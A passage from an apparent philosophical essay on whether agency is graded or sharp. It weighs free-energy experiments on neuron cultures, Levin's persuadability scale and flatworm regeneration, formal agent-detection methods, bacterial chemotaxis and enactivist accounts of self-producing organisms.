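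The result supports the hypothesis that unpredictable stimulation can steer a culture's activity, but the principle alone didn't predict this. Random stimulation has low surprisal for a culture that has received it all its life. To get the prediction, Kagan and colleagues had to assume that the neurons' model treats such input as improbable. If the cultures had got worse at the game, a supporter could have changed this assumption and kept the principle. Alternatively, random stimulation may disrupt whatever pattern of activity led to a miss, while patterns that lead to hits survive because nothing disturbs them. That would improve a culture's play whether or not the cells predicted anything.

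The experiment is even weaker evidence that persisting systems are agents. The cultures without feedback stayed alive like the others, and there is as much reason to say they had a Markov blanket, but they didn't improve, so persistence doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also kept all the cultures alive with warmth and nutrients, so playing well didn't help a culture survive.

### Predicting how a network will change

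Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) report a more exacting test in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*. They stimulated cultures of rat cortical neurons through electrodes. Two hidden sources, which switched on and off at random, determined the pulses. Each electrode usually followed one source but sometimes the other, so no single electrode reliably showed which source was on. Over many sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some mainly to the other.

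Isomura and colleagues then fitted a generative model to data from the early sessions and used it to predict how the responses and connections would change in later ones. The predictions were quite accurate. They also gave some cultures drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable. The drugs disrupted the separation of the two sources, as the model implied they would if excitability corresponds to prior beliefs about how often each source is on.

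This is better evidence than the match between active inference and the governor, because the researchers fixed the model before comparing it with the later data, which could have contradicted it. The result supports their model of how these networks change, but they acknowledge that applying the principle to cells requires committing to a particular theory of how neurons and synapses work. Their method relies on the equations for a certain type of neural network being mathematically equivalent to those for minimising free energy. A neuroscientist who used only the network equations would therefore make the same predictions without mentioning beliefs, much as an engineer can predict the governor from its setting. The experiment also can't show whether the cultures were agents, because it tested perception without action: nothing the neurons did affected the stimulation they received.

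Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, share Baltieri and colleagues' worry that a generative model may belong only to the observer. They recommend studying how a system produces its own anticipations. When the temperature rises, the bacterium *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration, as if it expected oxygen to run out soon. If warmth stops preceding oxygen loss, the bacteria can evolve over generations to weaken the link between temperature and respiration. Something in the cell functions as an expectation, and biologists can identify it without deciding whether the cell minimises free energy.

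## Is agency a matter of degree?

The expectation that biologists have found in *E. coli* is much simpler than a person's plans for retirement, but it does a similar job. Gradualists hold that the bacterium is an agent to a lesser degree than the person, and that there is no sharp line between agents and everything else. Two of them, Daniel Dennett and the biologist Michael Levin, judge how much of an agent something is by how an observer can best predict it or change what it does.

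### Predicting and persuading

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about how the thing is made. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its designer intended, so we can expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. For Dennett, something is an agent to the extent that we can predict its behavior well from the intentional stance.

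The intentional stance doesn't help explain how a stone falls. As Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices*, Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. Dennett regards the thermostat as the simplest artifact to which we can usefully apply the stance.

Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, addresses control as well as prediction. He places systems on a scale of "persuadability", according to the most efficient way of changing their behaviour.

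| System | Most efficient way to change it | What you need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Alter the mechanism | How the mechanism works |
| Thermostat | Change the set temperature | How to change the setting, but not how the thermostat reaches it |
| Dog | Train it with rewards and punishments | What it likes and dislikes, but not how its brain learns |
| Person | Give them a good argument | What they believe and care about |

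Levin thinks we should find a system's place on the scale of agency by experiment. If we place a thermostat too high, we credit it with hopes and dreams that don't help us predict it. If we place a pigeon too low, we end up trying to teach it to distinguish videos of dancing from videos of martial arts by controlling its neurons one by one, which nobody knows how to do. Training the pigeon is much easier because its brain makes the necessary changes itself.

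*There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, a later defence of persuadability, holds that overestimating agency is no worse than underestimating it. That seems too general, since how bad a mistake is depends on what we do as a result. In any case, the consequences of wrongly denying that something is an agent aren't evidence that it is one.

Levin also compares systems by how far their goals extend in space and time. A microbe may only follow a chemical gradient in its immediate surroundings. A rat can plan a little, but it can't care about what will happen in the next town in two months. A person can devote their life to the future of the planet. How far a system's goals extend is different from how far it can sense, since an astronomer can see a distant galaxy without having any goals for it.

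One difficulty with persuadability is that it depends on our tools. If neurosurgeons became good enough at rewiring pigeons, training would no longer be the most efficient method, and the pigeon would move down the scale without having changed. Levin accepts that estimates of agency depend on the observer, but then the scale partly measures what the observer can do.

### Flatworms with two heads

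Levin's best-known evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece. Their cells exchange electrical signals through channels called gap junctions. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes how researchers briefly blocked these channels with a drug in *Dugesia japonica*, and the worms regrew with a head at each end. When researchers later cut the two-headed worms again in plain water, the pieces still grew two heads, although the drug had long since left their tissues.

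In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, researchers cut pieces from worms of another species, just in front of the tail, and treated them with octanol, which also blocks gap junctions. Some of the pieces grew heads shaped like those of other species. Octanol washes out within hours and doesn't alter the worms' genes.

Levin interprets such results as changes to a goal. He describes one-headed worms that carry an altered voltage pattern and grow two heads if cut. He calls this pattern a false memory of what a correct worm looks like. Another electrical treatment can restore the normal pattern, much like resetting a thermostat.

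A sceptic would call the worm's altered voltage pattern a stable physical state. A light switch also stays where you put it and determines what happens when the power returns, but it doesn't remember anything in the ordinary sense. The altered voltages might cause a head to grow at each end without the cells comparing the worm's shape with a target. Levin's tadpoles are better evidence of such a comparison. He and his colleagues gave them misplaced eyes, nostrils and jaws, and most still became largely normal frogs. The organs moved along unusual paths, sometimes overshot and came back, and stopped in roughly the right places. This suggests that the tissue corrects errors, which would justify classing it with the thermostat. Biologists disagree about whether calling it an agent would explain anything more.

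### Numbers that sort themselves

A surprising ability in living tissue may always have some undiscovered mechanism behind it. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, therefore looked for surprising abilities in three short programs that students use to sort lists of numbers. Normally, a central program compares the numbers and moves them. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each number its own rule. In their version of bubble sort, a number swaps places with its left neighbour if it is the smaller of the two, or with its right neighbour if it is the larger. They also "froze" some numbers, which then didn't move even when the rule required it.

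Lists of 100 numbers sorted themselves in this way, and when some numbers were frozen, the self-sorting lists ended up with fewer errors than lists under central control. Zhang and colleagues measured progress by "sortedness", the percentage of numbers that are larger than the one before. Sortedness sometimes fell before rising further, which they call delayed gratification and compare to going around an obstacle. In the bubble sort version, their index of delayed gratification rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three. The index also rose slightly in the insertion sort version but showed no clear trend in the selection sort version. They say their results show "the beginnings of minimal agency".

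A short list shows why a sceptic might disagree. The list 2, 4, 1, 3 is 75% sorted, since Zhang and colleagues count the first number as correct. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3, which is 50% sorted. Two more swaps give 1, 2, 4, 3 (75%) and then 1, 2, 3, 4 (100%), so the list appears to have accepted a temporary setback.

But suppose we measure progress by counting all the pairs of numbers that are in the wrong order. This count starts at three, then falls to two, one and zero. In the bubble and insertion versions, numbers swap only with a neighbour that is on the wrong side of them, so every swap reduces the count by exactly one, whether or not other numbers are frozen. By this measure, the lists never move away from their goal, so the delayed gratification comes from the choice of measure.

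Zhang and colleagues also mixed numbers that followed different rules, and found that those with the same rule tended to cluster during sorting, although none of the rules includes an instruction to do so. In the mix of bubble and selection, the share of numbers with the same rule as the number before them rose from 50% to a peak of 72%. However, it reached 65% in a control where the two types followed the same rule, so the effect is smaller than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the clustering could arise because selection gets numbers to their places faster, which would not require any preference for numbers with the same rule.

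### The argument from continuity

Levin also has a general argument for gradualism that is independent of these experiments. Every person develops from a single cell, and every species descends from much simpler organisms. Levin finds it implausible that parents without true preferences ever had offspring that had them. Engineers can also fill any remaining gap by building hybrids, from people with electronic parts in their brains to robots guided by a few cultured brain cells. He concludes that looking for a line between true cognition and "just physics" is hopeless.

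The premises are plausible, but they don't show that everything has some agency, because things can lie clearly outside a blurred boundary. If you take a car apart one piece at a time, there is probably no single bolt whose removal stops it from being a car. It doesn't follow that the last bolt is a car to a very small degree. Similarly, there may be no first day on which a child can speak French, but a newborn baby can't speak it at all.

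Levin's remarks support both answers. He says a minimal kind of goal-directedness is present throughout physics. But he also says we shouldn't describe a thermos as knowing whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because thermodynamics already explains what it does. He could reply that the thermos has too little agency to be worth mentioning, but his test can't distinguish that from having none.

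Gradual change can also produce a threshold. In a nuclear chain reaction, suppose that each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation. If we begin with 1,000 neutrons, then after n generations we expect

1,000 × kⁿ

When k is 0.99, there will probably be none left after 1,000 generations, but when k is 1.01, there will be about 21 million. This small change in k determines whether the reaction dies out or grows.

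Self-maintenance could be similar. A network of molecules can last only if it replaces its parts at least as fast as they decay, so a small change in either rate can determine whether the network survives. If agency requires self-maintenance, a series of small chemical changes could therefore have produced the first agents quite abruptly.

Levin can fairly ask his opponents where the threshold for agency is, and he thinks nobody has proposed a convincing one. That is a good reason to distrust confident claims about which organisms really care about anything, but it isn't evidence that no threshold exists. Agency could also have degrees above a threshold. It might vary greatly among agents and still be absent from rocks, just as some people have more money than others and some have none.

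### One scale or several?

Levin compares systems by how far their goals reach and by how persuadable they are, and the two measures can rank systems differently. A route planner can find the best way across a continent, but in practice a driver can change what it does only by entering a new destination. A dog learns from rewards, though its goals may reach no further than this afternoon's walk. If we allow that the route planner has goals, it ranks above the dog in reach and below it in persuadability.

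We could combine persuadability and reach into a single score. Suppose we give the dog 8 for persuadability and 3 for reach, and the route planner 2 and 7. With equal weights, the dog scores 5.5 and the route planner 4.5. If reach counts for three-quarters of the total, the dog scores 4.25 and the route planner 5.75. Nothing about the dog or the route planner determines which weights to use, so there may be no answer to which is more of an agent.

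A system may not have a single place on the scale of persuadability. A good argument might be the best way to change how a woman votes, but medicine is a better way to treat her fever. The scale seems to apply to particular kinds of behaviour more than to whole systems.

Levin accepts much of this. He says that cognition isn't a single quantity, that his scale is not a ladder of evolutionary progress, and that researchers can add further dimensions. But then the claim that agency comes in degrees is much less definite. It would mean that systems differ in several ways that matter to agency, which someone who believes in a sharp line between agents and non-agents could also accept.

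### Agent or device?

Researchers have tried to make such comparisons exact. Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation about which kind of model better explains a system's behaviour. A device model directly specifies what the system does in each situation. An agent model specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best available step towards it. If we start by treating the two as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

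P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour according to the agent models, and M_d its probability according to the device models.

In their example, a triangle moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. It would be a device if it reacted only to its last move and to what is in front of it, and an agent if it were trying to reach one of the balloons. Suppose it takes six steps, each of which is the single best step towards the red balloon. If we ignore the other three balloons as possible goals, their formulas give M_g as 1/28.

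M_d depends on the route. If the triangle meets a new situation at every step, the device model has no earlier cases to use and gives each of the four directions a probability of 1/4. M_d is then (1/4)⁶, or 1/4,096, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 99%. But if the triangle meets the same situation six times and goes straight ahead each time, the device model gives that direction a higher probability after each step. M_d rises to 1/84, and the probability that the triangle is an agent falls to 75%.

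These figures express confidence that a system is an agent, not how much agency it has. A doctor who is 75% sure that a patient is pregnant doesn't think she is three-quarters pregnant. Similarly, being near the borderline doesn't make the thermostat half an agent. Orseau and colleagues put it there because "heat the room when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions.

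They also discuss AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, part of which can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this part would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So the method can favour an agent model even when the system only reacts to the current position. Anyone who thinks that agency requires comparing possible futures will also want to examine how the system chooses its moves.

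### Changing what actions do

Observation alone may not show whether a system acts for the sake of a result. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes a causal test, defining an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A dog that sits because sitting earns it biscuits would learn to bark if only barking earned them. A thermostat rewired to cool the room when it should heat it would go on making a cold room colder, so it does not meet the definition.

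The thermostat seems to fail the test, but the thermostat and its engineer pass if we treat them as one system, because an engineer who had known about the wiring would have designed the thermostat differently. Similarly, an individual *E. coli* bacterium may never change its response to warmth, but that response can evolve over generations. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables we include in the causal model.

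*From Prediction to Self* (2026) measures a different quantity, agency gain, by comparing two predictors. One receives information about a system's situation and its action, and the other only about the situation. The gain is how much the information about the action improves prediction. It falls to zero if the action never varies, because the second predictor can learn the action's effects without that information. A guard who stands at a door all night would score zero, although standing there is something he does. A switch that flips at random could score highly if it controlled the lights.

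### Does agency depend on the observer's frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency can be measured only relative to a frame, a set of prior choices that the system itself doesn't settle. Drawing on Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's definition, they say that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, pursue goals, and adapt its behaviour to them. They argue that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on the frame.

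Whether a system has goals depends on what we count as a goal. We could say that a broken thermostat which always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from numerical rewards. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every action is equally good, so any behaviour is consistent with that reward. Whether a system adapts also depends on what we count as a change. A working thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but it never changes the rule that it follows.

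Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that this would make agency a matter of perspective, and so no longer an objective feature of a system. That doesn't follow. A passenger may be at rest relative to a train and moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track, and both are objective facts.

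A better objection is to Abel and colleagues' claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Physicists have exact rules for converting speeds from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined their frames mathematically. Some frames are also more useful than others. If we say that a dog wants its ball, we can predict that the dog will look behind the sofa when the ball rolls there, but saying that a rock wants to roll downhill doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from physics. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose between frames by their predictive power, which would return us to Dennett's view.

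### Three classes of information processing

Kagan and colleagues, whose lead researcher also ran the Pong experiment, want a test based on what happens inside a system. They propose three classes. A Class I system simply passes on its input, perhaps making it larger or smaller:

R(t) = α(t) × I(t) + ε(t)

Here I is the input, R is the response, ε is noise, and α is a multiplier that doesn't depend on the input. A Class II system transforms its input in a more complicated way and may remember earlier inputs, but it always follows the same rule. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes in response to what the system has done:

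R(t) = Tₜ[I(t)] + ε(t)

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R(t))

where T is the current rule and G determines how it changes. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though they don't claim that all of them are.

They illustrate the second and third classes with simulations of a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. Under a regularly alternating voltage, the ordinary memristor settled into a repeating pattern. A modified version kept adjusting its own sensitivity, so its response drifted from one cycle to the next. The modified version therefore meets their condition for agency, although few people would call it an agent.

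Their treatment of the thermostat is confusing. They list on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, another name for the same kind of device, in Class II. We should be able to work out a Class I system's input from its response, apart from noise, but knowing that the heating is on doesn't tell us the exact temperature. In their simulation, the thermostat switches on and off on a fixed schedule regardless of its input, which makes it more like a timer.

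The line between Class II and Class III also depends partly on how we describe a system. The modified memristor adjusts its sensitivity according to equations that never change. If we count its sensitivity as part of its internal state, it has a more complicated state and a fixed rule, which puts it in Class II. If we count its sensitivity as part of the rule, it belongs in Class III. The same device therefore meets or fails Kagan and colleagues' condition for agency depending on which description we choose.

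## Does calling cells and plants agents explain anything?

Some biologists and philosophers think biology needs the concept of agency because explanations that start from genes leave something out. A plant that grows in shade often has larger, thinner leaves than a genetically identical plant in full sun, so its genes alone can't explain its leaves. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh (2022) see gaps of this kind in biologists' explanations of how organisms develop and inherit traits and where new traits come from. They hope to fill these gaps by studying agency, which they define as a living system's capacity to take part in its own development, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to its conditions. They say the term doesn't imply intention or consciousness.

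Denis Walsh, the philosopher among them, made a more general case in a 2015 book. Ball (2023) explains in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* that Walsh distinguishes object theories, which explain what a thing does by laws external to it, from agent theories, which explain it by the thing's own purposes. Newton's laws explain the fall of a cannonball. A pigeon dropped along with it breaks none of those laws, but to predict that it will fly off we have to assume that it doesn't want to hit the ground. *Forces, friction and fractionation*, a review of Walsh's book, calls his picture intuitive and recommends it as an alternative vocabulary for anyone tempted to think that biology is only about genes. But pigeons have brains, so few people would object to saying that they want something. Walsh's claim is about all organisms, and a bacterium is a better test of it.

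### One bacterium, two explanations

*Escherichia coli* swims by turning several long filaments. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forwards in a fairly straight run. When some turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which leaves it facing a more or less random direction. The cell can only change how long its runs last, so it can't aim at food.

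Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme called CheA, which attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY. When CheY carries phosphate, it makes the filaments turn clockwise. If an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell tumbles less often. Over the next few seconds, another enzyme attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which brings CheA back to its usual activity. The methyl groups therefore work as a short memory, so the cell tumbles less only while there is more aspartate around it than a few seconds earlier.

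This is enough to take it up a gradient. Suppose it swims back and forth along a line at 20 micrometres per second, its runs average 1.5 seconds up the gradient and 1 second down, and each tumble takes 0.1 seconds. One average run in each direction takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 micrometres down, in 2.7 seconds including the tumbles. It therefore climbs at about 3.7 micrometres per second, although it picks every direction at random.

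The agential explanation is much shorter. The bacterium needs food, there is more food in one direction, and the bacterium does what will get it there. We can compare the two explanations by what each would lead us to expect in different cases.

| Case | Expectation from the mechanism | Expectation from the goal of finding food |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in a gradient of aspartate, which it can use as food | It climbs | It climbs |
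| *E. coli* in a gradient of α-methylaspartate, which binds to the same receptors but is useless as food | It climbs | It doesn't climb, or soon gives up |
| *E. coli* without CheY | It swims in long runs and doesn't climb | It climbs |
| *Bacillus subtilis*, another bacterium, in a gradient of food | None, until we know its chemistry | It climbs |

In the second and third cases, the expectation based on the mechanism is the correct one. Someone who prefers the agential explanation could say that the bacterium mistakes α-methylaspartate for food, but we have to study its receptors to learn which chemicals will fool it, because we can't infer that from the goal of finding food.

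The fourth case supports the agential explanation better. In *B. subtilis*, attractants make CheA more active, and CheY with phosphate makes the runs longer. Both effects are the reverse of those in *E. coli*, yet *B. subtilis* also swims towards food. Someone who knew only the chemistry of *E. coli* couldn't have predicted this, and a description in terms of goals captures what the two species have in common. However, biologists already call this shared behaviour chemotaxis, and they explain it by the fact that bacteria that found food left more descendants.

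### The case against agency

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne centre their critique on that alternative. In *Biological agency* (2025), they accept that organisms from bacteria to trees tend towards some outcomes and away from others. They deny that biologists need agency to explain this, because mechanisms explain how organisms do it and natural selection explains why.

Sultan and her co-authors argue partly from physiology. When a part of an organism behaves differently in different conditions, they say, we have to explain the part by the whole system, which they think goes beyond explanation by mechanisms. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that biologists handle such cases by including more of the surroundings in the mechanism. The type of cell a stem cell becomes can depend on signals from nearby tissue, so biologists study those signals as well as the cell. Wholes can also affect their parts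 mechanically. For example, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, which nobody thinks is an agent, opens and closes the channels that control that voltage.

The idea that organisms take part in their own development puzzles DiFrisco and Gawne even more. It makes sense to say that a patient takes part in her treatment, because doctors could also treat her without asking what she wants. But an organism's development is just the organism going through the stages of its life, so it is hard to see how the organism could fail to take part. If the claim is that the whole organism controls its parts, they doubt that anyone could test it. An experimenter can change a yeast cell's temperature or remove one of its proteins, but she can't change the whole cell while leaving its parts as they were.

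Their argument from natural selection concerns how we know what an organism's goals are. We can't just look at the outcome an animal tends towards, because animals tend to die, whatever their starting point and however often they recover from illness, and death isn't their goal. We also can't rely on what looks good for the animal. Male antechinuses, which are small marsupials, mate so frantically that they bleed internally and die soon after the breeding season, while males that researchers keep away from females live longer. Whether this behaviour is adaptive depends on how many offspring it produces. Selection can also explain behaviour that goes wrong. Some insects lay eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water, because their ancestors' responses to such surfaces usually led them to ponds.

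DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that agency is a concept without a research programme. Saying that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing doesn't help us identify which molecules to study or predict when healing will fail. They challenge supporters to show what the concept can do for biological research that existing explanations can't do better.

### A cause or a phenomenon?

Philip Ball, a science writer who surveyed the field in 2023, replies in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* that the critics are attacking a claim that only some supporters of biological agency make. He agrees that agency isn't an alternative to mechanism or natural selection, and thinks we should use both to explain it. We could describe melting ice entirely in terms of water molecules and the bonds between them, but we don't conclude that melting doesn't exist.

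Ball also thinks that natural selection explains less than DiFrisco and Gawne suggest. Hunger is an adaptation, but physiologists still have to find out how it works. Similarly, natural selection explains why hares run from foxes, but not why a particular hare turns left, which depends on how tired it is, how close the fox is and what the ground is like. He suggests that a theory of agency would explain how organisms combine such information, set immediate goals and deal with conflicts between those goals.

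How far the critique succeeds depends on what supporters mean by agency. If they mean a cause in addition to mechanisms and selection, the critique seems right. Ball doesn't defend that view, but DiFrisco and Gawne are criticizing one that some supporters do take seriously. In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez and colleagues provisionally adopt the view that organisms initiate actions in a way that "defies strict determinism".

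If agency is only the name of a phenomenon, finding a mechanism for it is no objection. The question is then whether it names a single phenomenon. Ice and iron melt at very different temperatures, but physicists can describe both with the same general theory of changes of state. Nobody has yet produced a comparable theory that covers both a hare's escape and a bacterium's runs and tumbles. In *E. coli*, a few proteins and a short chemical memory seem to account for everything Ball would want a theory of agency to explain. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, argues that a scientific account must locate agency among the causes of what happens and show that some explanations need it. Ball's version could meet the first requirement by identifying agency with certain mechanisms, but the second is harder to meet once we know those mechanisms.

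The position of Sultan and her co-authors is less clear. In *Is Life Just Different?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026), Sultan says that DiFrisco and Gawne misunderstood her group's proposal, that there is nothing "spooky" in it, and that organisms' agency can be tested empirically. The plant in the shade shows that organisms respond flexibly to their conditions. But Samir Okasha tells the magazine that agency often seems to be "no more than a fancy synonym" for such flexibility, which biologists have always recognised. DiFrisco similarly regards talk of an organism deciding as shorthand for a mechanism, which may itself respond to context and conflicting signals.

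The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who thinks that all living things can act for reasons of their own, agrees that what the concept of agency adds is a key question. His colleague Henry Potter wants researchers to develop measures of different dimensions of agency. Quanta Magazine is sympathetic to the idea but concedes that there is no proper theory of agency yet.

The essay's best example of agency at work in evolution is behavioural drive. If some animals try a new food, their descendants face different selection pressures, and traits that help them eat it may spread. No gene made the first animals try that particular food. So what organisms do can affect how they evolve, and an account that mentioned only genes would miss this. But biologists have discussed such effects since the nineteenth century using the ordinary word "behaviour".

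### When talk of goals is useful

In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) take a middle position. They separate whether a system could have goals from whether it helps to talk as if it did.

Bourrat and Barron look for things that might have goals by imagining each one moved to a random place within its normal environment. A bacterium moved to another part of the pond can usually keep going and reproduce, so it is a candidate for having goals. A heart moved to another part of the body would die unless a surgeon reconnected it, so any goals belong to the animal. A honeybee colony passes the test, and so do some stretches of DNA that carry instructions for the enzymes they need to copy themselves within a cell. They call the test crude and claim only that it identifies candidates. They also think mechanisms could in principle explain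 everything a candidate does.

It is useful to say "the heart is for pumping blood", even though the heart fails the test. This description is much shorter than a full account of muscles, nerves and fluids, and it can suggest what to investigate next. But such descriptions can also mislead. Biologists once thought that the role of worker bees was to serve the queen, so they overlooked how much the workers collectively control her.

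If talk of goals can be useful for something that has none, such as the heart, its usefulness for bacteria doesn't show that bacteria are agents. Bacteria might still be agents, and Bourrat and Barron's candidates might have goals for some other reason.

### Could an experiment tell agency from a program?

Newman and colleagues look for evidence that would separate agency from behaviour fixed by evolution. They don't count an amoeba dividing at a certain mass as agency, because the amoeba has no choice about it. They do count a slime mould's path through a maze, which they regard as in some sense optional. To find more such behaviour, they suggest putting cells in settings their ancestors could never have met. One example is cells that navigate artificial mazes. Another is clusters of several thousand frog embryo cells, made by Levin and his colleagues, which also navigate mazes and gather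 loose cells into new clusters.

These results are remarkable, but a fixed rule can produce new behaviour in a new setting. *E. coli* will swim into a glass tube of aspartate, a setting its ancestors did not evolve in, because the usual changes in its runs take it there. Some cells solve mazes by breaking down the attractant around them. They soon use up what is in a short dead end, while more keeps arriving along the open route, so the gradient they create leads them to the exit. An observer who didn't know this might easily think the cells had worked out the way.

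Newman and colleagues also ask whether any behaviour would remain unexplained after researchers had considered all the relevant factors. If some did, it would be hard to tell whether agency, chance or an overlooked factor caused it. They accept that apparent choices may only reflect an observer's limited knowledge.

Changing what the behaviour achieves would be more informative. Psychologists have done this with rats that had learned to press a lever for food. When the researchers separately paired the food with illness, the rats pressed the lever less, which suggests that they had been pressing it to get the food. *Discovering Agents* uses the same idea in its causal test, in which a dog that sits for biscuits would learn to bark instead if barking earned them.

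We could try something similar with bacteria by giving them one gradient of α-methylaspartate after another. The mechanism described above gives us no reason to think that they would stop climbing. If they did stop, without any genetic change and while still able to swim normally, that would be evidence that an individual bacterium adjusts its behaviour according to its results. Biologists would then have a reason to look for a different mechanism, and talk of goals would have led to a discovery.

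### What follows for gradualism

DiFrisco and Gawne reject the argument from continuity, because flight also evolved gradually and it doesn't help to say that birds' wingless ancestors could already fly to a lesser degree. Ball replies that there are good definitions of agency that don't require conscious deliberation, so we have no reason to reserve the word for people. He is right that we can define it more broadly, but a definition that includes bacteria doesn't necessarily help us explain them.

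If calling a bacterium an agent adds no predictions once we know its chemistry, calling a pendulum or a governor an agent probably adds none either, since their workings are easier to describe. On a scale based on prediction, the bacterium would also rank lower as biologists learned more about it, like the pigeon with a brain that surgeons could rewire. Gradualists could avoid this by treating the degree of agency as a fact about the system itself, but they would need another way to measure it. Unlike the governor, which would be no worse off if the engine stopped, the bacterium has to find food to keep existing, and this difference doesn't depend on what we know.

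## What would make a system's goals its own?

The main rivals of the free energy account hold that a bacterium is an agent and a governor isn't, because only the bacterium must act to keep existing. They think a system has goals of its own only if it must keep producing itself, because only then can things go well or badly for the system, and not only for whoever uses it. Most of them are enactivists, and they trace the idea to Immanuel Kant.

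### Kant's watch

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant compared organisms with a watch. The parts of a watch exist for one another, since each wheel is there to move the next, but they don't make one another. A watchmaker made them all, and the watch can't replace a missing one. The parts of a tree both exist for one another and make one another. The leaves produce the sugar from which the tree grows its branches, and the branches grow new leaves.

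Kant thought that we have to judge organisms as though they had purposes, but that we can't know whether they really do. Enactivists go further and think we can say what an organism's purposes consist in by describing how it produces itself.

### What a candle flame lacks

The modern version of Kant's idea is organisational closure, an arrangement in which the parts that keep a system going also produce or maintain one another. A cell's membrane keeps its enzymes close enough together to react, and the enzymes make the molecules that form the membrane. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called such systems autopoietic, or self-producing. *Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) gives two conditions for autopoiesis. A network's processes must regenerate the relations between them, and the network must set itself apart from its surroundings as a distinct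 unit.

Organisms are also precarious, which means that their parts decay unless the organism's own activity keeps renewing them. A toy model of a cell shows how precariousness differs from closure:

dE/dt = aM − δE

dM/dt = bE − δM

Here E is the amount of enzyme and M is the amount of membrane. The membrane helps produce enzyme at a rate that depends on a, the enzyme produces membrane at a rate that depends on b, and both decay at rate δ. The cell has closure if a and b are both positive, and it is precarious if δ is positive.

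Suppose that all three rates are 0.1 per hour and that the cell begins with one unit of each component. Production then exactly balances decay. If a poison reduces the rate a to zero, 9% of the enzyme and 31% of the membrane will remain after a day. After two days, less than 1% of the enzyme and about 5% of the membrane will remain. In a watch, all three rates are close to zero, because the parts don't make one another and decay so slowly that they hardly need replacing.

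A candle flame is harder to classify. It is precarious, because it lasts only as long as it keeps burning. It also has something like closure, since its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the burning vapour produces more heat. If any of these steps stops, so do the others. But the flame makes neither the wick nor the wax, and it uses up both. A match can relight a candle, whereas food won't revive a cell that has been dead for a day, because the parts that would have used the food have broken down.

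The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio sharpen this difference by distinguishing processes from constraints. A constraint affects a process while staying much the same, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a reaction. A system has closure of constraints if its constraints depend on one another to be produced. The wick constrains the flow of wax, but the flame doesn't produce the wick. According to Fulda, this account excludes flames and hurricanes, which organise themselves without being agents, as well as artefacts, whose goals come from outside.

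Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, also thinks closure among processes isn't enough to make a system's goals its own. Rain fills the rivers and seas, and water evaporates from them to form more rain. These processes depend on one another, but we no longer think the weather wants anything. Nave argues that an organism is different because its activity rebuilds the structures that make the activity possible.

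### Three conditions for being an agent

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde derive three conditions for agency from the ordinary idea that an agent does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment.

The first is individuality: the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because it suits us to group them together. If every individual depended on an observer in this way, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this regress by using closure to settle what belongs to a system. A process belongs if it depends on other processes in the network and also helps to keep some of them going. A plant needs sunlight, but sunlight isn't part of the plant because it doesn't depend on any of the plant's processes.

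The second condition is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system itself modulates its exchange with the environment. It would be simpler to say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and still steers towards a target. Statistics about who influences whom don't settle the matter either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it interact with the air in almost the same way on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore use three equations:

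dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

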